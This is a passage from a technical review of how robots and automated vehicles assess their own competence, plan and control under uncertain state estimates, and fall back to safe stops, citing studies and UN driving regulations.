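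A low outcome score can also result from poor planning. Israelsen and colleagues took a road network where the truck had good prospects and tested a policy that the solver had not finished computing. Every simulated run fell short of the standard and the score was −1, which correctly predicted failure but did not show the cause. They therefore recommend reporting solver quality alongside the outcome score.

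Solver quality compares the rewards that the robot's own solver is likely to earn with those of a trusted solver, which has more time and computing power. The robot usually cannot run the trusted solver, so neural networks trained on 341 randomly generated road networks predict how it would perform on a new network. The software measures how far apart the two distributions of rewards are, checks which has the higher average, and scales the result to the range of rewards seen in training. Scores run from 0 to 2, and a score of 1 means that the two solvers are equally good.

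On a network of 13 junctions, solvers that looked six or more moves ahead did about as well as the trusted solver. On a network of 45 junctions, where the trusted solver looked 25 moves ahead, only those that looked 22 or 28 moves ahead matched it. A solver that looked one move ahead scored 0.83, better than those that looked 4 to 19 moves ahead. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the solvers in that range looked far enough ahead to make the truck hesitate, which lost it points for delay. A planner that has to cut its search short in an emergency could cause similar delays.

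Outcome assessment and solver quality are based on the numbers that come from solving the task, on the assumption that the task description is correct. Model quality, alignment and past experience concern the description itself, which offers much less to measure because designers build it from their own knowledge and their interpretation of what users want.

The quality of its model is the factor the machine can come closest to calculating. If the software has logs of earlier runs, established statistical tests can check whether the model's probabilities fit those logs. A robot on its first trip through a new building has no such logs. Which test to use is also still an open question for models that exist only as a simulator or a neural network.

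Alignment requires that the robot's rewards match the user's preferences and that its description include everything relevant. Existing methods can compare the rewards with the preferences, but there is no straightforward way to check that the description is complete. If the medicine robot's description has no state for "blocking an escape route", the robot can score well while blocking one.

A machine could draw on records of other machines' past experience. In the doughnut example, high fuel prices might lead the gang to wait in ambush instead of chasing the truck. The truck's model does not include this tactic, but another delivery company may already have encountered it. Designers would have to decide how much weight to give such evidence when the truck and the road are different.

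### Confidence reports and human supervisors

A score can help a supervisor decide whether to send the robot. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, summarise a study in which 255 paid online participants decided whether to send the doughnut truck. Some participants saw an outcome report, a solver-quality report or both, and a control group saw neither. The reports used words instead of numbers. Israelsen and Ahmed write that each participant judged 40 deliveries, but McGinley and Ahmed, in *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making*, give the number as 30.

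Participants earned one point for a successful delivery, lost one point for a capture, and lost a quarter of a point for refusing to send the truck. Under these rules, a participant should send the truck whenever its chance of success exceeds 37.5%. The reports had a strong positive effect on the total score and a weaker one on how much participants said they trusted the truck. They had a negligible effect on decision time, although the researchers had expected faster decisions.

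Whether a confidence report justifies sending the truck depends on the consequences of failure. If participants lost ten points when the truck was captured, they should send it only when its chance of success exceeds about 89%. A report of "good" confidence that justifies an ordinary delivery might therefore not justify one during a fire.

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, gave 155 online participants more control over a simulated robot crossing a grid. Participants could drive the robot themselves, let it drive itself or abort the mission. Hitting a crater ended the task, and debris knocked the robot off course when it drove itself. Before some tasks, participants saw a report such as "good confidence". One group's reports came from the outcome calculation, and another group's were random. Participants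 lost five points for a failure, three for an abort and a tenth of a point for each manual move.

Participants failed significantly less often with calculated reports than with none, and the effect was moderate. They also aborted more often, possibly because they learned from the reports how hard the task was. Trust rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. How the robot drove affected trust much more than the reports did. Participants in another group, where the robot chose half its moves at random, trusted it far less.

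The test for failures compared calculated reports with no reports, but not with random ones. Any message that prompted people to think about difficulty could therefore have produced some of the benefit. Israelsen and colleagues cite similar findings from an experiment that did compare calculated reports with random ones, and from one with a physical robot whose failures had visible consequences. In Conlon and colleagues' study, however, the map always showed where the robot was. The study therefore tested whether people can use a sound confidence report, which is easier than using one based on a wrong position.

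### Reassessment during the task

A score computed before departure goes out of date when the surroundings change. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) describes a method that recalculates the score only when an observation is surprising, because constant recalculation can waste computing power. Before departure, the software simulates the task and stores the predicted probabilities of observations at each step. During the task, it compares each observation with the stored prediction using the surprise index, the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed.

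Suppose the robot's model predicts no obstacles in view with probability 0.60, one with probability 0.30, two with 0.08 and three with 0.02. If the robot detects one obstacle, the index is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10. If it detects two, the index is 0.02, which is below the threshold of 0.05 that Conlon and colleagues used, so the software simulates the rest of the task again and reports a new score. Even if the model is right, the software will repeat the simulation on one step in ten. These false alarms only use computing time, since the new simulation will give much the same answer.

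The method was tested on a simulated robot that had to deliver cargo to one of three goals on a 50-by-50 grid, past craters that damaged it and dust that degraded its sensors. In one version of the test, the obstacles moved after ten steps but the robot's map was not updated. The robot made 100 attempts with each of three methods: choosing a goal at random, assessing its chances once at the start, and reassessing them on the way. Reassessment led to significantly more deliveries than either alternative. When the obstacles stayed put, it did no better than a single assessment, as expected. In a second test, the score fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they vanished.

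These results apply when the robot's map is out of date but the robot can still detect what is around it. The software's model of how the robot moves also exactly matched the simulated world's rules, an advantage no real robot has. *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making* (2023) explains that an observation may be surprising because something rare has happened or because the model is wrong, and that it is generally hard to tell which. Simulating again helps if the map was wrong, but if the model of motion is wrong, the new score contains the same mistake.

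### Closed-loop trust calibration

A machine can also use its self-assessment to decide when to ask for help. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that estimates its own chance of being right and the user's trust in it, and requests help when the two don't match. The system is meant to reduce needless interventions and overtrust, which means relying on a machine more than its ability justifies.

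Participants worked with software that labelled 50 photographs of animals and vehicles per session. For each photograph, the software either asked for help or declined it, and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to step in. Each participant used two versions of the software, which both labelled 80% of the images correctly. One version used the score of its chosen label as its confidence, while the other used a second neural network trained to predict whether the label was right.

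In the first round, with eight participants, trust was about 34% higher with the learned self-assessment. With it, participants overrode correct labels 4.1 times per session instead of 9.4, and let 2.4 wrong labels through instead of 4.8. The team's accuracy was 95% instead of 90%, roughly as expected given the wrong labels let through. In a second round with eight participants, trust was again higher with the learned self-assessment, by about 52%.

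Both versions adjusted their requests to the user, so the experiment shows the value of better self-assessment but does not isolate the value of that adjustment. The first round's rule for adjusting requests could also do harm in an emergency. The software asked for help when its confidence fell below 50%, and it lowered that threshold by five percentage points each time a participant ignored a request, so three ignored requests would bring it down to 35%. If an operator ignores requests because several robots need help at once, the software will ask less often when it may need help most. The second round replaced this rule with a network that predicted whether the person would help. The network could have the same effect if it learns that busy people refuse.

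All 16 participants were engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, which employs the researchers and has a patent pending on the technology. They had experience with AI and could see each photograph clearly. Warmsley and colleagues acknowledge that the task was much simpler than driving and that no known method can guarantee that a machine will assess itself accurately, especially in novel situations.

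### When the state estimate is wrong

A self-assessment that starts from a corrupted state estimate carries the same error. Suppose the medicine robot has drifted into the wrong wing of the hospital while its map still shows it on the right route. Every simulation starts from the false position, so the software computes the healthy score of 0.65 when the true score might be −0.30. Running ten thousand simulations instead of a hundred makes the score more precise but doesn't correct the error.

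Israelsen and colleagues accept much of this objection. They write that the data behind the scores come largely from the machine's own version of the task and "may be untrustworthy to start with", and that their framework, as a first step, assumes that perception works. Israelsen and Ahmed compare sound self-assessment to the error estimates of a correctly tuned Kalman filter, but slow spoofing can defeat those estimates too.

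If the estimator reports its uncertainty, the software can account for it in the score by starting its simulations from several possible positions. When the right wing and the wrong one are equally likely, the upper partial moment in the example is 2.2 and the lower is 1.8, and the score drops from 0.65 to 0.10. This works only if the estimator gives the wrong wing a realistic probability, because no simulation starts in a wing with zero probability.

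One reply to the objection is to use an independent monitor, a position check that does not rely on the wheel sensors or the cameras. It can warn that the estimate is unreliable, and the software can then withdraw its score. But the warning does not show whether the robot can still do the task. The software could compute a score for every position the monitor cannot rule out and act on the worst. That is safer, but if the monitor rules out few positions, the worst score will nearly always be bad and the robot will refuse tasks it could have done.

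The robot can also compare its predicted progress with its observed progress, but whether this reveals an error depends on how it observes its progress. If sprinklers have wet the floor and the wheels slip, the robot might move at 0.6 metres a second while its wheel sensors register one. After a minute, the map would show the predicted 60 metres of progress, although the robot had covered only 36, so the comparison would find no error. A radio tag on a door frame 50 metres along would reveal the problem, because the robot would reach it after 83 seconds instead of the expected 50. If the software waits ten seconds past the expected time before raising an alarm, it does so after a minute, when the map is already 24 metres out.

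In Conlon and colleagues' method, an alarm triggers a reassessment, which runs a new simulation from the state the robot has just observed. If that observation is wrong, it can set off the alarm and then corrupt the new result. The alarm does not correct the robot's position, so the robot needs a new position from a source it can trust before it reassesses.

Designers can also check past predictions against results. Israelsen and colleagues suggest the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. A lower score is better. A robot that predicts 70% and succeeds on 70% of its trips scores 0.21. If a fault cuts its success rate to 40% and it keeps predicting 70%, its score rises to 0.33, whereas a prediction of 40% would have scored 0.24. Measuring that difference reliably takes many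 trips, and a hospital may have records of thousands of trips on ordinary days but none during a fire.

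## Controlling a machine while its state is uncertain

Even with a self-assessment score, the machine still needs a way to choose its next move. The medicine robot in the smoky corridor could abandon its trip, but it can often complete the delivery, or at least keep moving safely, if its controller allows for the uncertainty. Many controllers instead treat the most likely state as the true one, an approach control engineers call certainty equivalence. If the most likely state is an empty corridor, a robot with this kind of controller drives at full speed whether the probability that the corridor is empty is 51% or 99.9%.

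Other controllers plan over all the states the machine might be in, limit the probability of breaking a safety rule, or keep a margin that widens as the estimate gets worse.

### Planning over beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) extends the Markov decision process, the kind of model behind the doughnut truck's plans, to machines that cannot observe their state directly. It adds a set of possible observations and a function O(z | s) for the probability of observation z in state s. The software keeps a belief, b, which assigns a probability to every state, and uses a policy to choose actions based on that belief. The goal is to maximise the expected value of Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ), where R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ at step t, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

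After each action and observation, the software updates the belief with Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(z | s′) × Pr(s′ | b, a) / Σ O(z | s″) × Pr(s″ | b, a)

Pr(s′ | b, a) is the predicted probability of reaching state s′ from the old belief, and the sum over all states s″ makes the new probabilities add up to one. The Kalman filter is the special case for linear systems with Gaussian errors.

A robot that relies on vision cannot compute the exact belief update, because nobody can specify the probability of every possible camera image. In *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026) replace the observation function O with the output of an image classifier. They prove that this gives the standard update if the classifier's probabilities are exact.

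Suppose the medicine robot predicts a 30% chance that a patient is lying ahead, and the classifier gives the smoky image a 5% chance of showing a blocked corridor. The update multiplies 0.30 by 0.05 and 0.70 by 0.95, then rescales, and the belief in a patient falls to 2.2%. If the penalty is 100 points for hitting the patient and 5 for stopping to check, the robot should check only when the belief is above 5%, so it drives on. A planner of this kind can choose to check even when checking brings no immediate reward, because the new observation improves later decisions. A certainty-equivalent controller assigns no value to that observation because it treats its current estimate as the true state.

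Because the classifier may be wrong about smoke, Schäfers and colleagues add two safeguards based on a score, u, that measures the classifier's uncertainty. The first replaces the classifier's output with equal weights for every state when u exceeds a threshold. In the example, the belief then stays at 30% and the robot checks. The second mixes the output with equal weights in proportion to u, and ignores the image once u reaches 0.5. If u is 0.4, the classifier's 5% becomes 23% and the belief falls only to 11%, so the robot still checks.

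Schäfers and colleagues tested the method in small simulated worlds. In one, a car had to cross a junction only if the traffic light was green and no ambulance was coming. It recognised the light's colour from photographs and the ambulance from sound. The table shows average scores over 1,000 episodes with clean photographs; higher is better.

| Planner | Score at the junction |
|---|---|
| Told the true colour of the light | −3.32 |
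| Classifier, no safeguard | −3.57 |
| Classifier, down-weighted when uncertain | −4.11 |
| Classifier, discarded when uncertain | −4.47 |
| Ignores the photographs | −15.4 |

The safeguards therefore reduced performance somewhat when nothing was wrong. When the researchers corrupted a growing share of the images, the version that discarded uncertain output still did better than ignoring images in every experiment. But the performance of all the versions fell more at the junction than in the other worlds. The classifier often misread noisy traffic lights there while its uncertainty score stayed low, so neither safeguard took effect.

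Discarding images can also do harm. In another environment, the software had to work out its position on a five-by-five grid from photographs of flowers, and the planner did best with no safeguard at all. Schäfers and colleagues suspect that the classifier was usually unsure between only a few of the many kinds of flower, so even an uncertain classification helped narrow down the position.

Their planner had 300 seconds to compute each policy, for worlds with few states and actions. Planning over beliefs becomes much harder as the number of states and actions grows, and vehicles more often use simpler rules.

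### Constraints that hold with a set probability

A chance constraint caps the probability of breaking a safety rule. It requires P(x is safe) ≥ 1 − ε, where x is the true state and ε is the accepted risk. For a car that must be able to stop before an obstacle, braking distance has to be shorter than the true distance with that probability. If the error in the estimated distance is Gaussian, the constraint becomes:

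v²/(2a) ≤ d − kσ

Here v is the car's speed, a its braking deceleration, d the estimated distance and σ the standard deviation of its error. k depends on the required certainty and is 3.09 for 99.9%. Suppose the software estimates that an obstacle is 20 metres ahead, and the car brakes at 4 m/s².

| Standard deviation | Distance the car can count on | Top speed, no reaction time | Top speed, one-second reaction time |
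|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 16.9 m | 11.6 m/s | 8.3 m/s |
| 4 m | 7.6 m | 7.8 m/s | 4.8 m/s |
| 7 m | none | none | none |

The formula leaves out reaction time, and the last column shows how much a one-second delay before braking would change the answer. With a standard deviation of 7 metres, no speed is acceptable, because the Gaussian model gives a 0.2% chance that the car has already reached the obstacle, which is above the permitted 0.1%.

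These speeds depend heavily on the assumption that large errors are as rare as a Gaussian curve implies. If designers know only the standard deviation and not the shape of the distribution, they need a margin of 31.6 standard deviations to guarantee a 99.9% probability that the error stays within it. Even a standard deviation of 1 metre would then rule out every speed.

A separate limit for each obstacle also lets risk build up over a journey. A car that met a thousand obstacles, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a collision, would have a 63% chance of hitting at least one. Zheng and colleagues instead apply the limit to the whole remaining trip, but they note that this problem is intractable to solve exactly.

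The uncertainty changes as the car drives. Until a new measurement arrives, a planner can predict its growth with the formula Pₜ₊₁ = APₜAᵀ + QΔt. P is the covariance of the error, A describes how an error at one step carries over to the next, and Q is the rate at which new noise enters over a time step Δt. Suppose the car is following a van 20 metres ahead and must allow for the van stopping instantly. The camera fails when the standard deviation is 1 metre for the gap and 1 m/s for the relative speed. Even if Q is zero, the standard deviation of the gap reaches 4 metres in just under four seconds, and after 6.4 seconds no speed is acceptable.

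*Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to predict Q for a full-size off-road vehicle that drives to a satellite-navigation waypoint without a map. The vehicle's planner simulates many trajectories and judges each one by the spread of its possible costs. An earlier version of the software capped the vehicle's speed according to how near or dense the hazards were, but those rules were hard to tune and made the vehicle drive too cautiously. Gibson and colleagues report that the vehicle drives faster and more safely with the new planner.

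They also found that penalising uncertainty directly was hard to tune, because a fast vehicle's future position is always uncertain, even in an open field where this does no harm. Similarly, in the stopping example, an error of 7 metres matters at 20 metres but would matter much less at 200. However, their model covers uncertainty about how the vehicle will move, such as whether it will slide in a turn, so it does not detect a failing camera.

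Designers can also handle uncertainty without assigning probabilities. *Predictive Control for Driving under Uncertain Road Geometry Estimated from Onboard Vision* (Trisovic, Carron and Zeilinger, 2025) describes a controller that generates several road shapes close to the one estimated from camera images, then plans a single sequence of steering and throttle commands that must keep the car on all of them. The tests simulated a 200-gram model car on a track 50 centimetres wide, with errors of up to about 9 centimetres in the estimated centre line. Planning for several shapes kept the car closer to the true centre line than planning for the best estimate alone.

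In that simulation, the car's position was known exactly and nothing else was on the track. Trisovic and colleagues also set in advance how much the road shapes could differ, so if smoke made the images worse, the sampled roads would stay just as close together and the true road could lie outside them. They therefore claim no formal guarantee.

### Barrier functions with a changing margin

A control barrier function, h(x), measures how far a machine in state x is from breaking a safety rule. It is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the limit. The controller may choose any command that satisfies dh/dt ≥ −γh, where γ is a positive constant. This lets h fall quickly when it is large, but the permitted rate shrinks to zero as h does. If the machine starts safe and always obeys the condition, it never crosses the limit.

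For the car, let h be the distance left over after a full stop, d − v²/(2a). The obstacle is stationary, so the condition works out as a limit on acceleration:

acceleration ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

Suppose the car is travelling at 8 m/s, 20 metres from the obstacle, and γ is 1 per second. It needs 8 metres to stop, so h is 12 metres and the car may accelerate by up to 2 m/s². To allow for estimation error, the software subtracts a margin of 3.09 standard deviations from h. If the standard deviation is 1 metre, the acceleration limit drops to about 0.5 m/s². If it is 3 metres, the car has to brake at 2.6 m/s² or more. If it is 4 metres, the car would have to brake at 4.2 m/s², which is more than its brakes can deliver.

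Designers usually put this condition in a safety filter, which changes the nominal controller's command only as much as the condition requires. The car can therefore continue its task as long as an acceptable command exists.

A fixed margin large enough for dense smoke would slow the robot even in clear air. *ATOM-CBF* (2025), by Yun and Azizan, describes a filter that widens its margin when measurements are unfamiliar. The filter estimates how far its learned perception is likely to be off on the current measurement, without knowing the true state or how conditions have changed. Yun and Azizan tested it in simulations of a small racing car with a laser scanner and a four-legged robot with a camera. The margin can shrink again when the sensors recover, but it depends on the uncertainty estimate, so it stays narrow if a misleading measurement looks familiar.

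A margin that grows quickly can also leave the controller with no acceptable command. Suppose the car is driving at 11 m/s with a standard deviation of 1 metre, which the 99.9% rule permits. Smoke then raises the standard deviation to 4 metres. The car needs 15.1 metres to stop but can now count on only 7.6. Full braking is still the best response, but it leaves about an 11% chance of a collision. To avoid this, the controller has to allow for the loss of a sensor before it happens.

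### Switching and gradual adjustment

*Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels* (Laine, Chiu and Tomlin, 2020) treats the loss of a sensor as a game, illustrated with a car avoiding a moving obstacle. The car commits to a manoeuvre, and the unseen obstacle then moves in the most harmful way it physically can. The safety kernel is the set of situations in which the car can still avoid a collision. The car's nominal controller can drive as long as the car stays inside the kernel. If the car loses sight of the obstacle or starts to leave the kernel, it switches to a precomputed manoeuvre.

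This method limits the car to a lower speed even when its sensors work. Suppose a pedestrian is standing exactly 20 metres ahead and the car must be able to stop before reaching them. Its top speed is 12.6 m/s if the pedestrian will certainly stay put, but 11.2 m/s if they might walk towards the car at 1.5 m/s while it brakes without sensor data. The method doesn't require a probability for what the pedestrian will do, but the estimate must be correct when the sensor fails, and the car must notice the failure at once.

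Another way to switch is to train a walking robot to move without the failed sensor. In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to climb and jump using a depth camera, and to walk using its joint and balance sensors when the camera is unreliable. They first trained a "teacher" network in simulation with an exact map of the terrain, which they hid at random on ordinary ground so that the network also learned to walk without it. A "student" network then learned to imitate the teacher from camera images. Another network, the gate, scores how reliable the image seems. It blocks visual information when the score falls below 0.5 and restores it only when the score reaches 0.8. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the robot from switching rapidly back and forth.

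Wang and colleagues ran 100 simulated episodes on each of five kinds of ground with strongly corrupted images.

| Version | Episodes completed, by terrain |
|---|---|
| Trained fallback and gate | 95–100% |
| Trained fallback, no gate or uncertainty estimate | 73–96% |
| No training without the terrain map | 0% |

Most of the benefit therefore came from teaching the robot to walk without vision. The gate added a smaller improvement, which was largest when the robot climbed stairs.

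A real robot was then tested with six kinds of image corruption, including a covered lens, a waving mirror and a flashlight aimed at the camera. It succeeded in 173 of 180 trials over flat ground and stairs at three commanded speeds. All seven failures were on stairs, and five involved heavy motion blur. The blur mixed each image with earlier ones, so it may have shown plausible stairs in slightly the wrong place.

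Wang and colleagues' corruption tests cover walking but leave out jumps and high platforms because the robot cannot prepare for an obstacle it cannot detect. Switching kept the robot upright, but the robot could no longer do its most demanding tasks, such as the jumps it can make with a working camera.

Simply repeating the last good command is another way to switch, but it can be worse than using poor information. Ahmari, Hemmati and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Vision-Only Heading Alignment for UAV–UGV Cooperative Systems*, studied a drone that aligns its heading with a ground vehicle. Their software accepts a new heading only if the vehicle looks large enough in the image and recent predictions agree closely. Otherwise, it either freezes the last command or moves it part of the way towards the new prediction:

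new command = (1 − α) × old command + α × predicted heading

The fraction α is between 0 and 1. Ahmari and colleagues tested these rules on recorded laboratory data, with true headings from a motion-capture system. They added artificial noise to the vehicle's size or position in the image. The table gives the average error of the commands.

| Condition | Always use the prediction | Freeze when doubtful | Blend when doubtful |
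|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 0.09° | 0.10° | 0.10° |
| Heaviest size noise | 0.23° | 0.35° | 0.25° |
| Heaviest position noise | 0.75° | 3.22° | 0.50° |

With the heaviest position noise, the software accepted only 1.6% of predictions, so its frozen commands were smooth but increasingly out of date. Blending worked much better, but it beat unfiltered predictions only in that condition. It helped there partly because the artificial noise averaged out over time. If a knocked camera shifted every prediction by ten degrees, blending would steadily move the command towards the wrong heading. The recorded data also could not show how a bad command would change the drone's next view.

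Gradual adjustment suits a heading because a value between two headings is also a usable heading. Wang and colleagues chose a hard switch for their robot because the teacher had only received complete terrain information or none. Half-strength visual information would have been a new and possibly misleading input.

### Undetected faults and misplaced confidence

In the stopping example, suppose the software reports a standard deviation of 1 metre when the true figure is 4 metres. It permits a speed of 11.6 m/s, and if the car then has to stop, the chance of a collision is 22% instead of 0.1%. Late detection is just as serious, because the car travels 11.6 metres for each second before the software detects the obstacle, and the safety margin is only 3.1 metres.

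The alternatives that Zheng and colleagues call proactive prepare for several possibilities until the software can determine which is true. Suppose a shape 20 metres ahead could be a person or a shadow, and the camera can distinguish the two at 12 metres. A proactive planner slows the car to 9.8 m/s by that point, the highest speed from which it can still stop in 12 metres. The car then brakes if the shape is a person and otherwise continues. The planner keeps both options even if a person is unlikely, so it does not depend on the exact probability. But it only prepares for possibilities in its model. Zheng and colleagues define contingencies as "known unknowns", events whose form the designers know in advance but whose timing they don't.

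Perception contracts are another way to reduce the dependence on fault detection. A contract specifies, for each true state, the range of estimates that the perception software may produce. The software's estimates must always fall within this range, a condition called conformance, and the controller must keep the machine safe for every estimate in the range.

The true state is unknown while the machine is running, so *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses the contract to work backwards from the estimate to the possible true states. Suppose the estimated distance to the car ahead is always between 90% and 130% of the true distance. If the estimate is 26 metres, the true distance is between 20 and 28.9 metres. If any distance in that range is dangerous, the correction software passes the riskiest one, 20 metres, to the controller. It does not wait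 for a fault alarm or estimate how likely the danger is.

Miao and colleagues tested the correction on simulated cruise control in different weather and on different roads. In 45 scenarios where the original system broke a safety rule, the correction kept the car safe in 33 (73%). The journey took 2.8% longer on average in the corrected scenarios. The sample includes only failures, so the results measure how often the correction prevents a safety violation, not the accident rate in ordinary driving.

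The paper attributes the other 12 failures to imperfect conformance, meaning that some of the reverse ranges, which a neural network had learned from data, did not contain the true state. The method therefore assumes that the training data covered errors like the present one, instead of assuming that the software will detect a fault.

PROOF partly relaxes both assumptions in the review. Wang and colleagues say that their uncertainty signal is not a calibrated probability, since they trained the gate directly to recognise corrupted images. In simulation, the gate closed on 97% of corrupted steps when the kind of corruption had appeared in training, but on only 76% when it was new. A missed fault need not be disastrous, because even the version without a gate usually kept walking. On upward stairs, however, that version completed only 73% of episodes, compared with 95% with the gate.

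Wider ranges would cover more unfamiliar errors but slow the car more. If the true distance could be as little as half the estimate, a car with an estimate of 26 metres would have to plan for 13, and its top speed would fall from 12.6 m/s, the limit for 20 metres, to 10.2 m/s. If the range extended down to zero, the car could not move forward.

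## Falling back to a safer state, and when stopping is dangerous

When a machine's state estimate is so poor that no speed or command is acceptable, it needs a fallback that works with whatever information is left. For most ground machines, that fallback is to stop, which can be dangerous in the wrong place.

### A trusted controller in reserve

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University worked out a way to use software that nobody can fully verify. Their Simplex design pairs a capable but unproven controller with a simple, trusted one, and adds a monitor that switches control between them. Engineers call this general approach runtime assurance. One of Sha's examples is the Boeing 777, whose flight computers run a sophisticated set of control laws and keep a simpler set, based on the older 747's, as a backup.

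Like the safety kernel for a car that loses a sensor, the monitor only has to switch to the trusted controller before the machine leaves the recoverable set, the states from which that controller could still keep the machine safe. The monitor does not have to evaluate whether the capable controller makes good decisions.

Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at 8 m/s, the trusted controller brakes at 4 m/s², and the monitor checks every half second. The car needs 8 metres to stop, so a designer might set the monitor to switch to the trusted controller at 8 metres. If the obstacle is 8.1 metres away at one check, the capable controller keeps driving until the next. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² during that half second, the car will be doing 9 m/s with only 3.9 metres left. The trusted controller will then brake as intended, but too late to prevent the car from hitting the obstacle at about 7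 m/s.

The monitor therefore has to allow for the worst that the capable controller could do before the next check. It should switch if:

d < vT + uT²/2 + (v + uT)²/(2a)

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, T the time between checks, u the greatest acceleration the capable controller can command, and a the braking deceleration. For this car the threshold is 14.4 metres. Checking ten times a second would lower it to 9.2 metres.

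The formula uses the true distance, which the monitor does not know. If the estimate is 10 metres too long, the monitor switches when the obstacle is only 4.4 metres away, and the car hits it at more than 5 m/s. Simplex protects against bad decisions by the capable controller, but if both controllers and the monitor share a false estimate, all three can fail. If the error has a known bound, designers can add that bound to the threshold. They can also give the monitor its own sensor, or choose a trusted controller that needs less information, such as one that brakes in a straight line instead of using a map to steer to the nearest wall.

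Switching back needs a stricter threshold than switching away. After half a second of braking, the car in the example is down to 6 m/s with almost 11 metres left, and the formula now requires only 9.4 metres. A monitor with a single threshold would return the car to the controller that had just driven it to the limit, and that controller could accelerate again and force another switch half a second later. Designers avoid this by requiring a larger margin before the return, as with the two camera thresholds in Wang and colleagues' walking robot. They often also require the margin to hold for a set time.

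Switching to the trusted controller also takes less evidence than switching back. One suspicious reading may be enough, because a false alarm often causes only some delay. A normal reading afterward is weak grounds for switching back, since the fault may have corrupted that reading too.

### The fallback ladder

A machine may have several fallbacks and try them in order. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, describe a design in which a robot generates a set of short candidate actions, a learned model ranks them, and a "shield" of fixed rules rejects the unsafe ones. One rule permits an action only if the robot could still make a pre-checked stop at the end of it, which is meant to keep the robot in the recoverable set. If the shield rejects every candidate, the robot turns to a ladder of four fallbacks:

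1. Stop, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance.
2. Back out to the most recent position where an acceptable action existed.
3. Replan, with more numerous and more varied candidates over a shorter period.
4. Call a person to operate the robot remotely.

Stopping is the first step and needs the least information. Backing out relies on a stored path, which a patient or a hose may have blocked since the robot came through. Zhong and colleagues write that the robot tries each step until one succeeds, and that it can always stop as long as its estimate of free space is sound. Taken literally, this means the robot would never get past the first step, so the other three make sense only as ways to get a stopped robot moving again. In a fire, there is a case for calling the person while the robot is still braking, because people need time to understand a scene.

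Zhong and colleagues tested the design on simulated manipulation tasks, with 600 attempts per version.

| Version | Completed task | Collided | Got stuck | Fallback rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| Simple collision check | 53% | 11% | 14% | 6% |
| Full shield | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Full shield and learned ranking | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |

The full shield prevented most collisions, but its guarantee covers only the hazards in its model. The shield also left the robot stuck more often, though the learned ranking brought that rate below its original level. The researchers work for a robotics company and have not yet tried the system on a real robot.

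They argue that developers should publish how often a robot reaches each step of the ladder alongside its collision rate, because a robot that stops constantly is safe but useless. Their own results include only one overall fallback rate, which doesn't show how many calls for help the control room staff must handle. Suppose two fleets each make 1,000 trips an hour and fall back on 8% of them. If one resolves seven out of eight fallbacks by replanning and the other resolves none, the first makes 10 calls for help an hour and the second makes 80. A breakdown by step could also give early warning of a failing sensor, if robots in one building began backing out more often while collisions stayed at zero.

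### The minimal risk condition

For road vehicles, the final fallback state is called a minimal risk condition. SAE's J3016 defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Stopping in the current lane, leaving the traffic lane or driving back to a depot can all qualify. The British standards body BSI gives a similar definition in *Minimal risk condition* (2023) and notes that the form it takes depends heavily on the conditions for which the system was designed.

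UN Regulation 157 (2020) covers cars that keep their lane on motorways while the driver does something else. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting, though it may start at once after a severe failure. Under the original version of the regulation, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill in its lane, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s².

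A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems, number 185, uses the term "mitigated risk condition". It specifies when a vehicle must reach that condition, but not how or where, according to proposed guidance summarised in *ADS guidance and interpretation document* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Under the guidance, the vehicle should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, and the examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking space. A co-chair of the drafting group explained, in session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), that the regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. The manufacturer therefore has to make the case that its choice of stopping place is safe.

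The reporting rules may not reveal a bad choice of stopping place. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an April proposal in which SAE noted that manufacturers must report failing to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not stopping successfully in an unsafe place or conflicts with other traffic on the way. The text does not define an unsafe stopping place. A car that halted in the middle lane of a motorway could therefore count as a successful stop.

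News outlets reported that Regulation 185 was adopted after a vote on 24 June 2026. The vote approved the same rules under two international agreements, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which does not provide for this.

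Under the 1958 agreement, however, the regulation is still a draft. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a wait of roughly one month, which does not fit that timetable. In September 2026 the United Kingdom submitted a paper, which GlobalAutoRegs also lists, on open questions about how to define the condition, how to assess its risk and what duties follow once a vehicle reaches it.

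### Machines that cannot stop

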